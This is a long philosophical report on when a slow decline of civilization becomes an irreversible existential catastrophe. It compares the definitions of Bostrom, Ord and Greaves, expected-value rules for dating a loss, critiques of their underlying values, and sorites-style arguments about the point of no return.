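# When a slow decline of civilization becomes irreversible

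## Why a slow decline can count as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of humanity or its successors, or the permanent loss of most of their long-term potential. The concept dates from the early 2000s and is now common in writing about nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and powerful new technologies. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that discussion tends to centre on discrete events with a fairly clear start and end, but that the term also covers catastrophes that unfold slowly, and even some that nobody notices.

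The standard definitions of existential catastrophe require a loss to be permanent, but not sudden. A slow decline that permanently reduces civilization's potential therefore belongs in the same category as extinction if the reduction is large enough. A decline from which civilization later recovers is a setback, however severe. The two can look exactly alike while they are under way, which raises the question of when a recoverable decline becomes irreversible.

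### The definitions and their terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one that, if it came about, would either annihilate the intelligent life that arose on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he changed annihilation to *premature* extinction and specified potential "for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, rather than the chance of it.

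Whether a slow decline counts as an existential catastrophe depends mostly on whether it is permanent. In 2002 Bostrom separated terminal risks from endurable ones, and he classed a transitory worldwide "dark age" and a decade-long Nazi-style empire as endurable. He meant that humanity could eventually recover from them, not that they were acceptable.

A decline can count as permanent even if recovery isn't strictly impossible. Bostrom calls a flawed future irremediable if nobody could feasibly put it right afterwards. Ord, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, counts a collapse of civilization as existential even if a remote chance of recovery remains. Even extinction meets only this weaker standard, since another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years before the sun overheats the Earth. If permanence required certainty that recovery would never happen, no decline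 that left survivors could ever count as an existential catastrophe.

"Drastically" refers to the size of the loss. Bostrom describes a dismal outcome as one that allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realised. Ord writes that the greater part of the potential must be gone and very little remain, and he acknowledges that he leaves the thresholds vague. This vagueness is harmless for extinction but matters more for a gradual decline, because the loss may grow from a third to a half to nine tenths with no agreed threshold. Convergence Analysis does not count lasting losses short of "the vast majority" as existential catastrophes, but adds that they may still be important.

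"Potential" refers to how good a future humanity could still have. In a 2019 talk, Ord described it in terms of the futures that remain open. On this account, extinction eliminates all but one, and a ruined world that nobody can rebuild leaves only a narrow range of meagre ones. He deliberately does not specify how the set of possible futures determines the amount of potential, and authors disagree about how to measure it. Potential differs from present conditions, so a poor and frightened society may have far more of it than a rich and contented one.

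Bostrom also uses the term "technological maturity" to mark how far development could go. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. Such a civilization could, among other things, easily and quickly settle space on a large scale and redesign human biology, but maturity doesn't determine whether or how it would use these abilities.

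### Slow cases in Bostrom's two classifications

The 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of people with greatly enhanced abilities and lifespans. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", the slow case, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.

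Bostrom's main example is competition. Agents that spend some of their resources on play or other pursuits with no economic use gradually dwindle as they lose ground to agents that spend everything on growth. This could happen without anyone choosing it and without a sudden disaster. Bostrom presents the argument as a suggestive narrative and says explicitly that it is not a proof, so it is weak evidence that such an erosion will happen. He adds that the process might take a very long time, but near-term choices may decide whether it happens at all, because a competitive race could be difficult or impossible to stop once it has begun. Preventing the process from starting, he writes, may be the only feasible way to avoid the outcome.

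The 2013 classification drops these names and uses technological maturity as its dividing line. Besides human extinction, it has three classes of catastrophe, and each can unfold slowly.

Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse and not recover, level off somewhat above its present state, or repeatedly collapse and rebuild until it dies out. Bostrom points out that these outcomes are hard to sustain. One might expect survivors of even a complete collapse to rebuild eventually, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not, for instance because some critical resource is gone for good. The longer a plateau or cycle lasts, the more likely it is that something breaks the pattern and leads to either maturity or extinction. Any claim that a slow decline is existential therefore needs both evidence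 that things are getting worse and a mechanism that keeps them from getting better.

In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismal and cannot be remedied. It may fail to use its powers well. Bostrom gives the example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities unused, which he says would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". Or humanity may use its powers well only for a time. In what Bostrom calls ephemeral realisation, a mature civilization begins excellently but is doomed to degenerate by the way it reached maturity, perhaps because it has split into factions that nobody can reunite.

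Subsequent ruination, the remaining class, covers a civilization that reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently. Its history might look the same as that of ephemeral realisation, with a golden age followed by a long decay. In ephemeral realisation, however, a lasting good outcome is already out of reach during the golden age, whereas in subsequent ruination people lose the chance of one only afterwards.

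### Three dates

A slow decline therefore has three distinct dates. The onset is when conditions begin to worsen. The point of no return is the last time at which some feasible course of action would still bring recovery with an acceptable probability. The date of visibility is when the bad outcome is plain to see. These dates may be centuries apart in a slow decline, whereas in an asteroid impact they may be so close together that nobody needs to distinguish them.

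Ord dates a delayed catastrophe to its point of no return. In the passages on climate change that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that his central concern is that present actions might "all but lock in" a later disaster, more than that humanity would end this century. If so, he says, the present could still be the time of the existential catastrophe, because that is when humanity's potential would be destroyed. His probability estimates for the next hundred years follow the same rule, so for a catastrophe with delayed effects they give the chance that the point of no return falls within the century.

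The example illustrates how to date a catastrophe and is not a prediction. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he finds it difficult to imagine even very severe climate change destroying humanity, though he would put the chance of surviving it at no more than perhaps 99 percent. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling.

The dating rule rests on the idea of lock-in, a process that makes a state of affairs progressively harder to leave. Ord describes the loss of potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. He compares it to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at once, but the choice may already have fixed a bad outcome for the adult. Ord's comparison can be extended. A child who misses a year of school can usually catch up, but a person who starts to learn at forty will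 find it much harder. The parents' decision is the onset, and the point of no return comes at some later age that neither they nor the child could easily identify.

The three dates need not come in that order. Ruin may be visible everywhere while the survivors can still rebuild, in which case visibility comes before the point of no return. There may also be no onset, or no date when the outcome becomes visible. Ord's examples include a society that irrevocably gives up further technological progress, which has no onset because nothing declines. They also include worlds that forever fail to recognise some form of injustice, where the people never see the bad outcome. Only the point of no return is present in every case, and it is the hardest to observe because what people could still do can change without any change in how they live.

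### Why a comfortable stagnation can be worse than a terrible setback

Suppose a war kills most of the world's people and their descendants live wretchedly for ten thousand years, but civilization then recovers and achieves everything it could ever have achieved. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this is a setback. If instead nobody suffers unusually, but the world settles at about its present level of comfort until the Earth is no longer habitable, that is an existential catastrophe under the same definitions, provided humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. Most people would call the war and its aftermath a catastrophe, but might not object to the stagnation at all.

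A slow decline can count as an existential catastrophe because even a partial loss becomes enormous if it is permanent. Bostrom's most modest estimate of what is at stake assumes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. A war that removed everything of value for ten thousand years would destroy one part in a hundred thousand of that future. A comfortable world that permanently realised only a tenth of its potential value would lose nine tenths of it, or ninety thousand times as much. The tenth is an invented figure, but the ranking hardly depends on it, since any permanent shortfall of more than one part in a hundred thousand outweighs the loss from the war. If people could also settle other worlds, staying on Earth would lose far more in absolute terms. Bostrom accordingly calls a delay of several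 million years "brief".

The same arithmetic gives a reason to fear setbacks when recovery is uncertain. The first history assumed that civilization would recover. If the war instead left a one percent chance that it never did, the expected loss from that chance alone would be about a thousand times greater than the loss from the ten thousand years. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, made a related point by comparing peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the less deadly war, because only the death of everyone ends all the history that could have followed.

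This argument assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom states this assumption without trying to prove it. Critics object to the resulting priorities. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that he sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and leaves disasters of mass suffering in a lesser category. He does rank those disasters lower, though his bar is permanence, not extinction alone. *Democratising Risk* calls Bostrom's definitions techno-utopian, which is somewhat fair because they treat a failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe in itself. A reader who doubts that a stagnant but decent world is a tragedy can still accept the narrower claim that a bad state is much worse when there is no way out of it.

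That claim makes an existential catastrophe hard to identify as it happens. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a totalitarian regime that has just taken over the world and seems highly likely to last forever. An observer at the time could not be certain that it would, so if only the actual outcome counts, the takeover might not have been an existential catastrophe. That observer has a definite event to judge, but people living through a slow decline may not. They also cannot find the point of no return by trial and error, because they could not recover after passing it. This leaves open what determines that point and whether anyone could know of it in time.

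## How the measure of loss changes the date

To date the loss of most of humanity's potential, one has to decide how to measure potential. Greaves surveys the possible measures in order to define existential catastrophe, not to date it, but each definition also works as a rule for dating a loss. One rule uses the value that humanity in fact loses. Another uses the expected value of the future, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability given the available evidence. A variant uses objective chances instead. The remaining rule uses only the value of the best future that is still possible. The choice of rule can move the date of a slow decline by centuries, and some rules give no date at all.

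Greaves measures value against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Losing half the value of the future therefore means ending up halfway in value between the future people could have expected and immediate extinction. Measuring from this baseline excludes value that would exist anyway, such as happy lives among aliens whom humans never meet. A future worse than extinction counts as a loss of more than 100% of the future's value.

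### Value lost in fact

On the simplest rule, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody can apply this rule with certainty at the time, as the example of a seemingly permanent dictatorship showed. The rule can also make the date strangely early. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. The small delay changes which people are born later, and a century afterwards one result is a permanent totalitarian takeover. On this rule, the date of the catastrophe is when the person was helped across the road, rather than when the takeover happened.

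Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not absurd. It wouldn't justify spending anything to prevent people from crossing roads, since beforehand *not* helping was just as likely to lead to disaster. The problem is worse for a slow decline, because a decline that lasts for centuries has a great many causes of this kind, and the rule gives no reason to choose one of their dates over another.

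One way to exclude the road-crossing is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. Greaves rejects this because almost all the harm of an existential catastrophe lies in the long future that follows it, so even the standard examples would not count as existential catastrophes. A better test is whether the path from the event to the loss was reasonably predictable. But predictability depends on how probable that path was beforehand, so it is simpler to measure expected value directly.

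### Expected value on the evidence

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had already proposed such a definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They call an existential catastrophe an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves thinks something close to this may be the best definition, but that it leaves unclear which probabilities to use and what it means for an event to change them.

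She first considers evidential probabilities, which express how strongly a body of evidence supports each possibility. These change whenever the evidence does, so a rule that followed them over time would often date the loss to when people learned of it rather than when it happened. In her case "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. On ordinary people's evidence, expected value falls somewhat at the takeover and much further when they discover the truth. If they never discover it, the larger fall never comes. Extinction produces an even odder result, because it leaves nobody whose evidence could change.

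Greaves therefore starts with the evidence at one time and considers how the probabilities would change supposing that the event occurs. The more familiar of two ways to do this is conditioning, which gives the probabilities that would be reasonable for someone who learned that the event had occurred. Conditioning on the discovery in "Secret lock-in" makes a permanent dictatorship much more probable, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it is better described as only evidence of one.

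The alternative, counterfactual imaging, is to work out what would follow if the event happened, holding fixed everything the event does not cause. For example, someone who learns that a barometer's needle has dropped should expect a storm, but pushing the needle down would not cause one. Discovering a lock-in does not cause it either, so imaging on the discovery leaves the probability of lock-in unchanged. Imaging on the arrival of a permanent dictatorship lowers expected value enormously, whether or not anyone would ever find out. Greaves prefers this version, though she says her arguments for it are not watertight.

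The same reasoning applies to slower losses. If a census shows that a civilization shrank past recovery fifty years earlier, the loss occurred then, not when the census was published.

This method works poorly for events that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known this since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it, so supposing that it occurred changes nothing. Greaves suggests using the evidence from just before the event. That is easy enough for a takeover, but for a slow decline it may be unclear which moment counts as "just before". The whole decline counts as a loss if we use evidence from its beginning, but only the remaining half does if we use evidence from halfway through.

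### Expected value on objective chances

A different solution is to use objective chances, meaning the chances that things really have whether or not anyone knows them. The chance that a dictatorship will last forever can be close to 1 while every one of its subjects expects it to fall. There is then no need to suppose an event and work out its consequences, because the rule can simply compare the chances at two times. On Greaves's version, which she numbers Candidate definition 4.4, an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t1 and a later time t2 if and only if:

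E[V, p<sub>t1</sub>] − E[V, p<sub>t2</sub>] > α × (E[V, p<sub>t1</sub>] − E[V, p<sub>t1</sub><sup>X</sup>])

- V gives the value of each complete way the world could go.
- p<sub>t1</sub> and p<sub>t2</sub> are the objective chances of those ways at the earlier and the later time.
- E[V, p] is the expected value, the average of V weighted by the chances p.
- X is the proposition that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly.
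- p<sub>t1</sub><sup>X</sup> is what the chances at t1 become after imaging on X, that is, on the supposition that this extinction happens.
- α is a fraction below 1 that counts as "large".

The left side is the expected value lost between the two times. The bracket on the right is everything humanity stood to lose at t1. (The printed formula has t2 in the last term, but Greaves's explanation refers to t1.) In "Secret lock-in", the formula gives the date of the takeover, because the chance of recovery collapses then and the discovery doesn't lower it further.

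Cotton-Barratt and Ord also had objective probabilities in mind. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one of them said they chose these so that learning bad news would not itself be the catastrophe. When a reader doubted that such probabilities exist, the author suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed but does not know everything.

If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the future that happens has a probability of 1 at all times, and no event ever changes the expected value. Greaves replies that we reasonably give a fair coin a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics is deterministic. President Kennedy likewise put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Such chances are relative to a large-scale description of the world, and there are many such descriptions. A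 demographer's theory and a political historian's might give the same declining society different chances of recovery, and the formula would then give a different date for each.

Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because of this complication, though she says a reader could reasonably choose chances. There is a good reason to choose them for a slow decline, because imaging needs a definite event to suppose, which a slow decline may not contain, whereas the formula needs only two times.

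### Why potential amounts to expected value

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by lost potential, not expected value. Greaves considers three ways to make "potential" precise. The most literal equates it with the value of the best future that is still possible. Potential in this sense might fall as options disappear, but it can never rise, because a future that was once impossible cannot become possible later.

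She argues that in practice the date might never come, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, there is some tiny probability that a quantum fluctuation would recreate humanity atom for atom. One could restrict the rule to realistic possibilities, but a possibility is realistic only if it is probable enough, so the rule would again depend on probabilities.

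In Greaves's less fanciful case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a global dictatorship takes over and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and that life under the regime is worth 0, the same as extinction. If freedom was certain before the takeover, expected value drops from 100 to 1. The best possible future is still worth 100, so potential, read literally, has not changed. Greaves concludes that an event can be an existential catastrophe merely because it shifts a lot of probability from much better futures to much worse ones. She therefore holds that potential, properly understood, is expected value or something very like it, since that is the kind of measure that reflects such shifts.

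The other reading she considers is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. She rejects it because many existential catastrophes are terrible because people will not follow that course. If we assume that they will, a permanent dictatorship no longer counts as an existential catastrophe.

This objection matters for the point of no return, which depends on feasible actions and so is closer to the reading that Greaves rejects. Imagine a declining society that has a cheap and certain remedy but only a 1 percent chance of ever agreeing to use it. If all its future value depends on the remedy, 99 percent of the expected value is gone, but the society has not passed the point of no return because it could still act. The two dates can therefore be far apart. Both are valid, since we need the expected value to judge how bad the situation is and the feasible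 actions to decide whether to keep trying.

### Why permanence is a separate condition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached their definition through a similar case, in which a regime takes over and humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. They thought this should count as an existential catastrophe, since we should try to avoid it for the same reasons as any other. But if humanity then escaped, it would be odd to say it had permanently lost its potential. Defining the catastrophe as a loss of expected value removes this difficulty. The takeover destroys most of the expected value, and if the chance of escape later disappears, most of the remainder is lost in a second existential catastrophe. If humanity does escape, expected value rises again, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, from Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

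In the version with a 1 percent escape hatch, the second catastrophe removes only a hundredth of what humanity had at first. It still counts as an existential catastrophe, because the fraction lost is measured against what remained just before it. A long decline could therefore contain many existential catastrophes, each much smaller in absolute terms than the one before.

Expected value also doesn't measure how a loss is spread over time. In another of Greaves's cases, "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates more people this century than could be expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, expected value falls as far as it would in an extinction, even though humanity recovers completely within two centuries.

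Greaves considers the case unrealistic. Her preferred definition requires the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. She includes permanence to focus the definition on the cases that worry people in practice, in which welfare stays low across the whole future.

Whether a loss is "permanent" depends on when we start counting. If we always count from the 2020s, the total will always include the sadist's victims, so the loss never goes away. Greaves points out that we can instead take each later time in turn and count only the value still to come. By that test, the loss is over after 2200. This second sense of "permanent" separates a setback from a permanent curtailment, because people in a society that has recovered have as good a future ahead of them as they would have had otherwise.

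Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that "permanent" is too strong a condition, since it excludes a civilization that is crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. Such a civilization might lose nearly all the value it could ever have had and still pass Greaves's test for recovery. A related problem arises if the 1 percent chance of escape comes true, because the loss then turns out not to have been permanent. Greaves suggests describing the whole history as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe, but that requires judging permanence by what was likely at the time of the takeover, not by what happened later.

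### A decline of 2 percent a year

An example invented for this report shows how these rules apply to a slow decline. Suppose immediate extinction is worth 0, and the expected value of the future starts at 100 and falls each year by 2 percent of what is left. It is 98 after one year, about 82 after ten years, just below 50 after 35 years, and just below 10 after 114 years.

A gradual fall in expected value differs from a decline in living conditions that everyone can foresee. Expected value already accounts for whatever is foreseeable, so if it were clear in the first year that the decline would run its full course, most of the value would be lost that year. For expected value to keep falling, something must go worse each year than it might have, such as a reform failing when it had a small chance of passing. Living conditions can therefore worsen gradually after a sudden loss of expected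 value, or hold steady while expected value gradually falls.

| Period compared | Expected value lost | More than 50%? | More than 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | No | No |
| 10 years | 18% | No | No |
| 25 years | 40% | No | No |
| 35 years | 51% | Yes | No |
| 100 years | 87% | Yes | No |
| 114 years | just over 90% | Yes | Yes |

No single year of the decline is an existential catastrophe on any reasonable choice of the threshold α. If α is 50 percent, the first 35 years together count as one. If α is 90 percent, it takes the first 114 years, so the catastrophe ends 79 years later. Greaves says that one might set α at 90 percent but that 50 percent would also be reasonable. She calls this vagueness desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague.

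The length of the period matters just as much. Her formula doesn't specify how far apart t1 and t2 may be. If an analyst compares only periods of 25 years, each one loses about 40 percent of its starting value, and none passes the 50 percent threshold. After three centuries, less than a quarter of 1 percent of the original value remains, yet no catastrophe has occurred. If the analyst compares periods of 35 years, every period is a catastrophe, including the one from year 0 to year 35 and the one from year 10 to year 45. If periods can be any length, the decline does eventually count as a catastrophe, but the formula shows only that it occurred sometime between the beginning and the end of the period, not on what date.

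The vagueness that Greaves welcomes doesn't mean that nothing was lost or that the loss was small, but it is a practical problem for anyone who has to assess a risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that definitions of this kind do not specify how severe the loss must be or how likely it must be to last. Two careful assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same facts. A precise α would not resolve their other doubt, which is whether anyone can make the necessary forecasts for a system as complicated as human society when economists struggle to predict GDP even a year ahead.

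### Whose idea of a good future

The value function V, so far unspecified, can change the date more than any choice of probabilities. Cremer and Kemp argue that writers on existential risk usually base it on their own contested values. Bostrom's standard is technological maturity, so a world where people live sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress belongs in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp think many people would probably find this unintuitive. They trace this classification to a combination of transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond present human nature, total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of well-being, and a strong form of longtermism, which gives the far future priority over the present. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, similarly describe the first wave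 of research on existential risk as resting on a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that being unusual does not make a moral view false, but they argue that one group's values should not determine what counts as a disaster for everyone. Torres goes further and says that no facts could settle a dispute about what "potential" means. An anarcho-primitivist might think that humanity will reach its full potential only when it returns to hunting and gathering, and would therefore see a long decline from industry to foraging as a recovery.

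Another invented history shows how far the date can move. In year 0, a stable world government permanently ends technological progress, and people go on living comfortably. Ten thousand years later, industry and agriculture fail for good, and the survivors live by foraging. They die out after a million years. If the measure of loss is failing to reach technological maturity, the catastrophe comes in year 0. If only a collapse or an extinction counts, it comes in year 10,000. If only extinction counts, it comes after a million years. If the extinction must also be premature, and a million years seems long enough for a species to last, there is no catastrophe.

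Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a similar case to argue against counting only extinction. In their example, a totalitarian regime makes escape impossible and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and nobody survives. A definition based on extinction dates the catastrophe to the eruption, but they think the worst of the damage happened at the takeover, after which it was only a matter of time before something caused human extinction.

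The argument is weaker than it looks because it doesn't separate what we value from when we count it as lost. Someone who cares only about human survival can set V to survival and still use Greaves's formula. If the takeover greatly shortened humanity's expected survival time, it was already a catastrophe by that measure, thousands of years before the eruption. In the invented history, the ban on new technology was likewise a catastrophe if it left people permanently unable to deflect an asteroid. A critic can therefore reject technological maturity as the standard and still date the catastrophe earlier than the last death.

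People also disagree about the values behind definitions of extinction and collapse. Cremer and Kemp themselves object that *The Precipice* treats a permanent return to non-agricultural life as an existential catastrophe without explaining why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. Torres points out that a definition based on the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would include our gradual evolution into a wiser and kinder species. Greaves avoids this by referring to intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, but that wording already reflects a view about what matters in human beings. Extinction is still the easier case because people can agree that it has happened even if they disagree about whether it would be bad.

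Defenders have replied to the charge that their definitions assume particular values. Bostrom says that losing the chance of technological maturity is an enormous loss on the face of it, because a mature civilization could use its abilities to create outcomes of great value. He also says that the simple assumptions he uses to add up the value of lives could be relaxed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord take "value" to mean whatever we care about, which can include equality or freedom as well as technological power. In the discussion of their report, one of them accepted that people with different moral views would disagree about which events are catastrophes, and thought this appropriate, but also granted that a definition based on extinction avoids the disagreement and that this counts in its favour.

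Greaves gives another reason not to limit the definition to extinction. Some people doubt that premature extinction would be very bad, for instance because they give great weight to preventing suffering or to the harm humans do to other animals. Many of them would still regard a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe, so a definition that left it out would be of little use to them.

Cremer and Kemp reply that leaving "value" undefined hides the problem, because researchers must define it before they can identify any risk. Ord hopes to make humanity safe first and then reflect at length on what its potential is, but Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell whether humanity is safe without knowing what it must not lose. Their proposal allows scholars to study more than extinction, but it separates the study of how catastrophes and extinction happen from the ethics of which futures are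 worth having. They suggest that the ethical work begin with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

This would settle many of the dictatorship cases, because people with very different values can agree that the takeover was a disaster and can use the same probabilities to date it. It would not settle the case of the comfortable plateau, where two people may agree about every event and every probability, yet one dates the catastrophe to the year that progress stopped and the other sees no catastrophe.

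## The objection that no single step makes the difference

If a civilization loses 2 percent of its expected value each year, no single year is a catastrophe, but a century of such years is. This suggests an objection to the idea of a point of no return. If no single day turns a reversible decline into an irreversible one, then it seems that no decline ever becomes irreversible, however long it lasts.

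The objection is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The original argument concludes that a million grains of wheat do not make a heap, because one grain does not, and adding one more never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Such an argument needs a series whose neighbouring members hardly differ, such as the stages of a slow decline, and a word that is true at one end and false at the other, such as "irreversible".

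### The argument and its mirror image

Applied to a decline, the optimistic version runs as follows:

1. Recovery is possible today.
2. If recovery is possible on one day, it is still possible on the next.
3. Therefore recovery will always be possible, however far the decline goes.

Sorites arguments come in pairs, as philosophers already recognised in antiquity. The pessimistic version starts from the other end:

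1. At the end of the decline, recovery is impossible.
2. If recovery is impossible on one day, it was already impossible the day before.
3. Therefore recovery was impossible from the start.

The optimistic version encourages people to put things off. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the everyday form the "mañana paradox", in which an unwelcome task has to be done, but it never seems to matter whether one does it today or tomorrow. The pessimistic version encourages people to give up, since it implies that nothing is left to save.

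The two versions have opposite conclusions, but their second premises are logically equivalent. If recovery never goes from possible to impossible between one day and the next, then any day on which it is impossible must follow another such day. The versions differ only in their first premises, since one assumes that recovery is possible at the beginning of the decline and the other that it is impossible at the end. Anyone who accepts both assumptions must therefore reject the premise the versions share.

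Rejecting the claim that no single step makes the difference means accepting that one does. If recovery is possible on the first day of a decline and impossible on the last, there must be at least one day when it is possible followed by a day when it is not. A point of no return requires this, but it is hard to believe that a civilization in slow decline could still recover on a Tuesday and no longer could on the Wednesday.

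### A vague word, a falling chance and a hidden threshold

The second premise can seem true for very different reasons, and the objection doesn't distinguish between them.

One reason that no single step seems to make the difference is that the words are vague. Suppose that historians have a complete record of a decline and agree about every event and every probability. They may still disagree about whether the loss was "drastic" by a certain year, or whether the poorer society that followed counts as a recovery, and more research would not help. They could choose a cut-off, such as Greaves's fraction α, and then a single day would make the difference, but only because they had chosen it. The law does this when it makes people adults on their eighteenth birthday. Although that date is arbitrary, nobody concludes that there are no adults or that newborn babies are adults.

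The premise can also seem true because the chance of recovery falls smoothly. Suppose it is 90 percent today and falls by a hundredth of a percentage point each day. After 4,000 days, or about eleven years, it is 50 percent, and after 9,000 days it is zero. On any day before then, the chance will be about the same the next day, but this does not show that it will be about the same in twenty years, because the daily drops add up.

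Small steps can also do great harm, so a tiny reduction in the chance of recovery isn't negligible. If all 10<sup>16</sup> lives in Bostrom's most modest estimate depend on recovery, a day that lowers the chance of it by one part in ten thousand means a loss of a trillion lives in expectation. The expected loss from one day would be very large even if the future held far fewer lives.

Finally, the decline may have a sharp threshold that nobody can see. Suppose survivors can restart farming only from one store of old seed, which they haven't opened in years. On some day the last viable seed dies. The second premise is false on that day, although no survivor could say which day it is. Physical tipping points can work the same way.

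A hidden threshold and a smoothly falling chance can look the same to the people who face them. Suppose a survivor is 90 percent confident that the seed is still good, and thinks it equally likely to fail on any of the next 9,000 days. If she doesn't open the store, she should lower her confidence by a hundredth of a percentage point a day, as in the earlier example. The expected loss from waiting another day is also the same. But she has a reason to look inside the store, because she could learn whether it is already too late. If the chance itself is falling, there may be nothing comparable to inspect.

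Real declines are likely to mix all of these cases. A society may lose its chance of recovery gradually, with a few sudden drops that nobody notices, while its members disagree about what "recovery" means. Only that disagreement about words calls for a theory of vagueness.

### What theories of vagueness imply

In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) names the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular accounts of vague language. All three block the sorites argument, but they differ on whether a point of no return exists.

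The epistemic theory holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. On this view, a heap begins at a specific number of grains, so the second premise is false. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people's use of a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody could know all the relevant facts about that use or how they determine the boundary. He also argues that inexact knowledge requires a margin for error, so we can know that something is blue only if things of very slightly different colours are blue too.

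The margin for error limits what people can know during a slow decline. Suppose they can know that recovery is possible on one day only if it is also possible on the next. Then they cannot know it on the last day that recovery is possible, so they must lose this knowledge before recovery becomes impossible. Similarly, they cannot know that it is too late until some time after it has become too late. The same reasoning applies to any sharp threshold that people can measure only roughly, so it holds even if the epistemic theory is wrong about words.

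Even the theory's supporters admit that it is hard to believe. It also gives little reason to care about the boundary it describes. If the way people use the word "drastic" somehow sets the boundary at a loss of 71.3 percent, a society that crosses it loses no more that day than it did the day before. The death of the last viable seed, by contrast, matters regardless of how people use the word.

Supervaluationists think that the meanings of vague words really are unsettled. On their view, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose that a "drastic loss" could reasonably mean a loss of more than 50 percent, more than 90 percent, or more than any figure in between. For the civilization that loses 2 percent a year, the claim that it has suffered a drastic loss is then false until year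 35, neither true nor false from year 35 until year 114, and true from year 114 on.

On this view, it is true that the loss became drastic in some year, because every way of drawing the line places the change in some year. But it is not true of any particular year that the loss became drastic then, because different ways of drawing the line give different years. Critics find this combination odd. Supervaluationists reply that there would be a sharp boundary only if one particular year were the right answer.

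This lets us say that a slow decline became irreversible between an early date and a late one. A cautious planner could treat the early date as the deadline. But the two dates are not sharp either. If a loss of more than 50 percent is an acceptable meaning of "drastic", it is hard to see why a loss of more than 49 percent isn't. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for most theories that divide cases into clear and borderline.

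On a degree theory, a sentence can be partly true. "Recovery is possible" might be completely true at the beginning of the decline, half true in the middle and completely false at the end. In a common version, from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of complete truth by however much less true its second part is than its first. If each day makes "recovery is possible" less true by 0.0001, then every conditional step of the sorites argument is true to degree 0.9999. Each step seems harmless because it is nearly true, but the shortfalls add up over thousands of steps. It therefore becomes gradually truer that it is too late, and no single day is the last on which recovery is possible.

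Critics ask where such numbers could come from. They also point out that some things cannot be ranked on a single scale, such as two reddish patches that differ in both hue and brightness. Similarly, it may be impossible to say whether a society that has kept its technical knowledge but lost its freedom is closer to recovery than one that has kept its freedom but lost its technical knowledge.

A degree of truth also differs from a probability. A patient with a 10 percent chance of survival will either live or die, and a civilization with a 10 percent chance of recovery may likewise face two definite outcomes. The degree theory describes how well the word "possible" fits a chance that small, but it doesn't give the chance itself.

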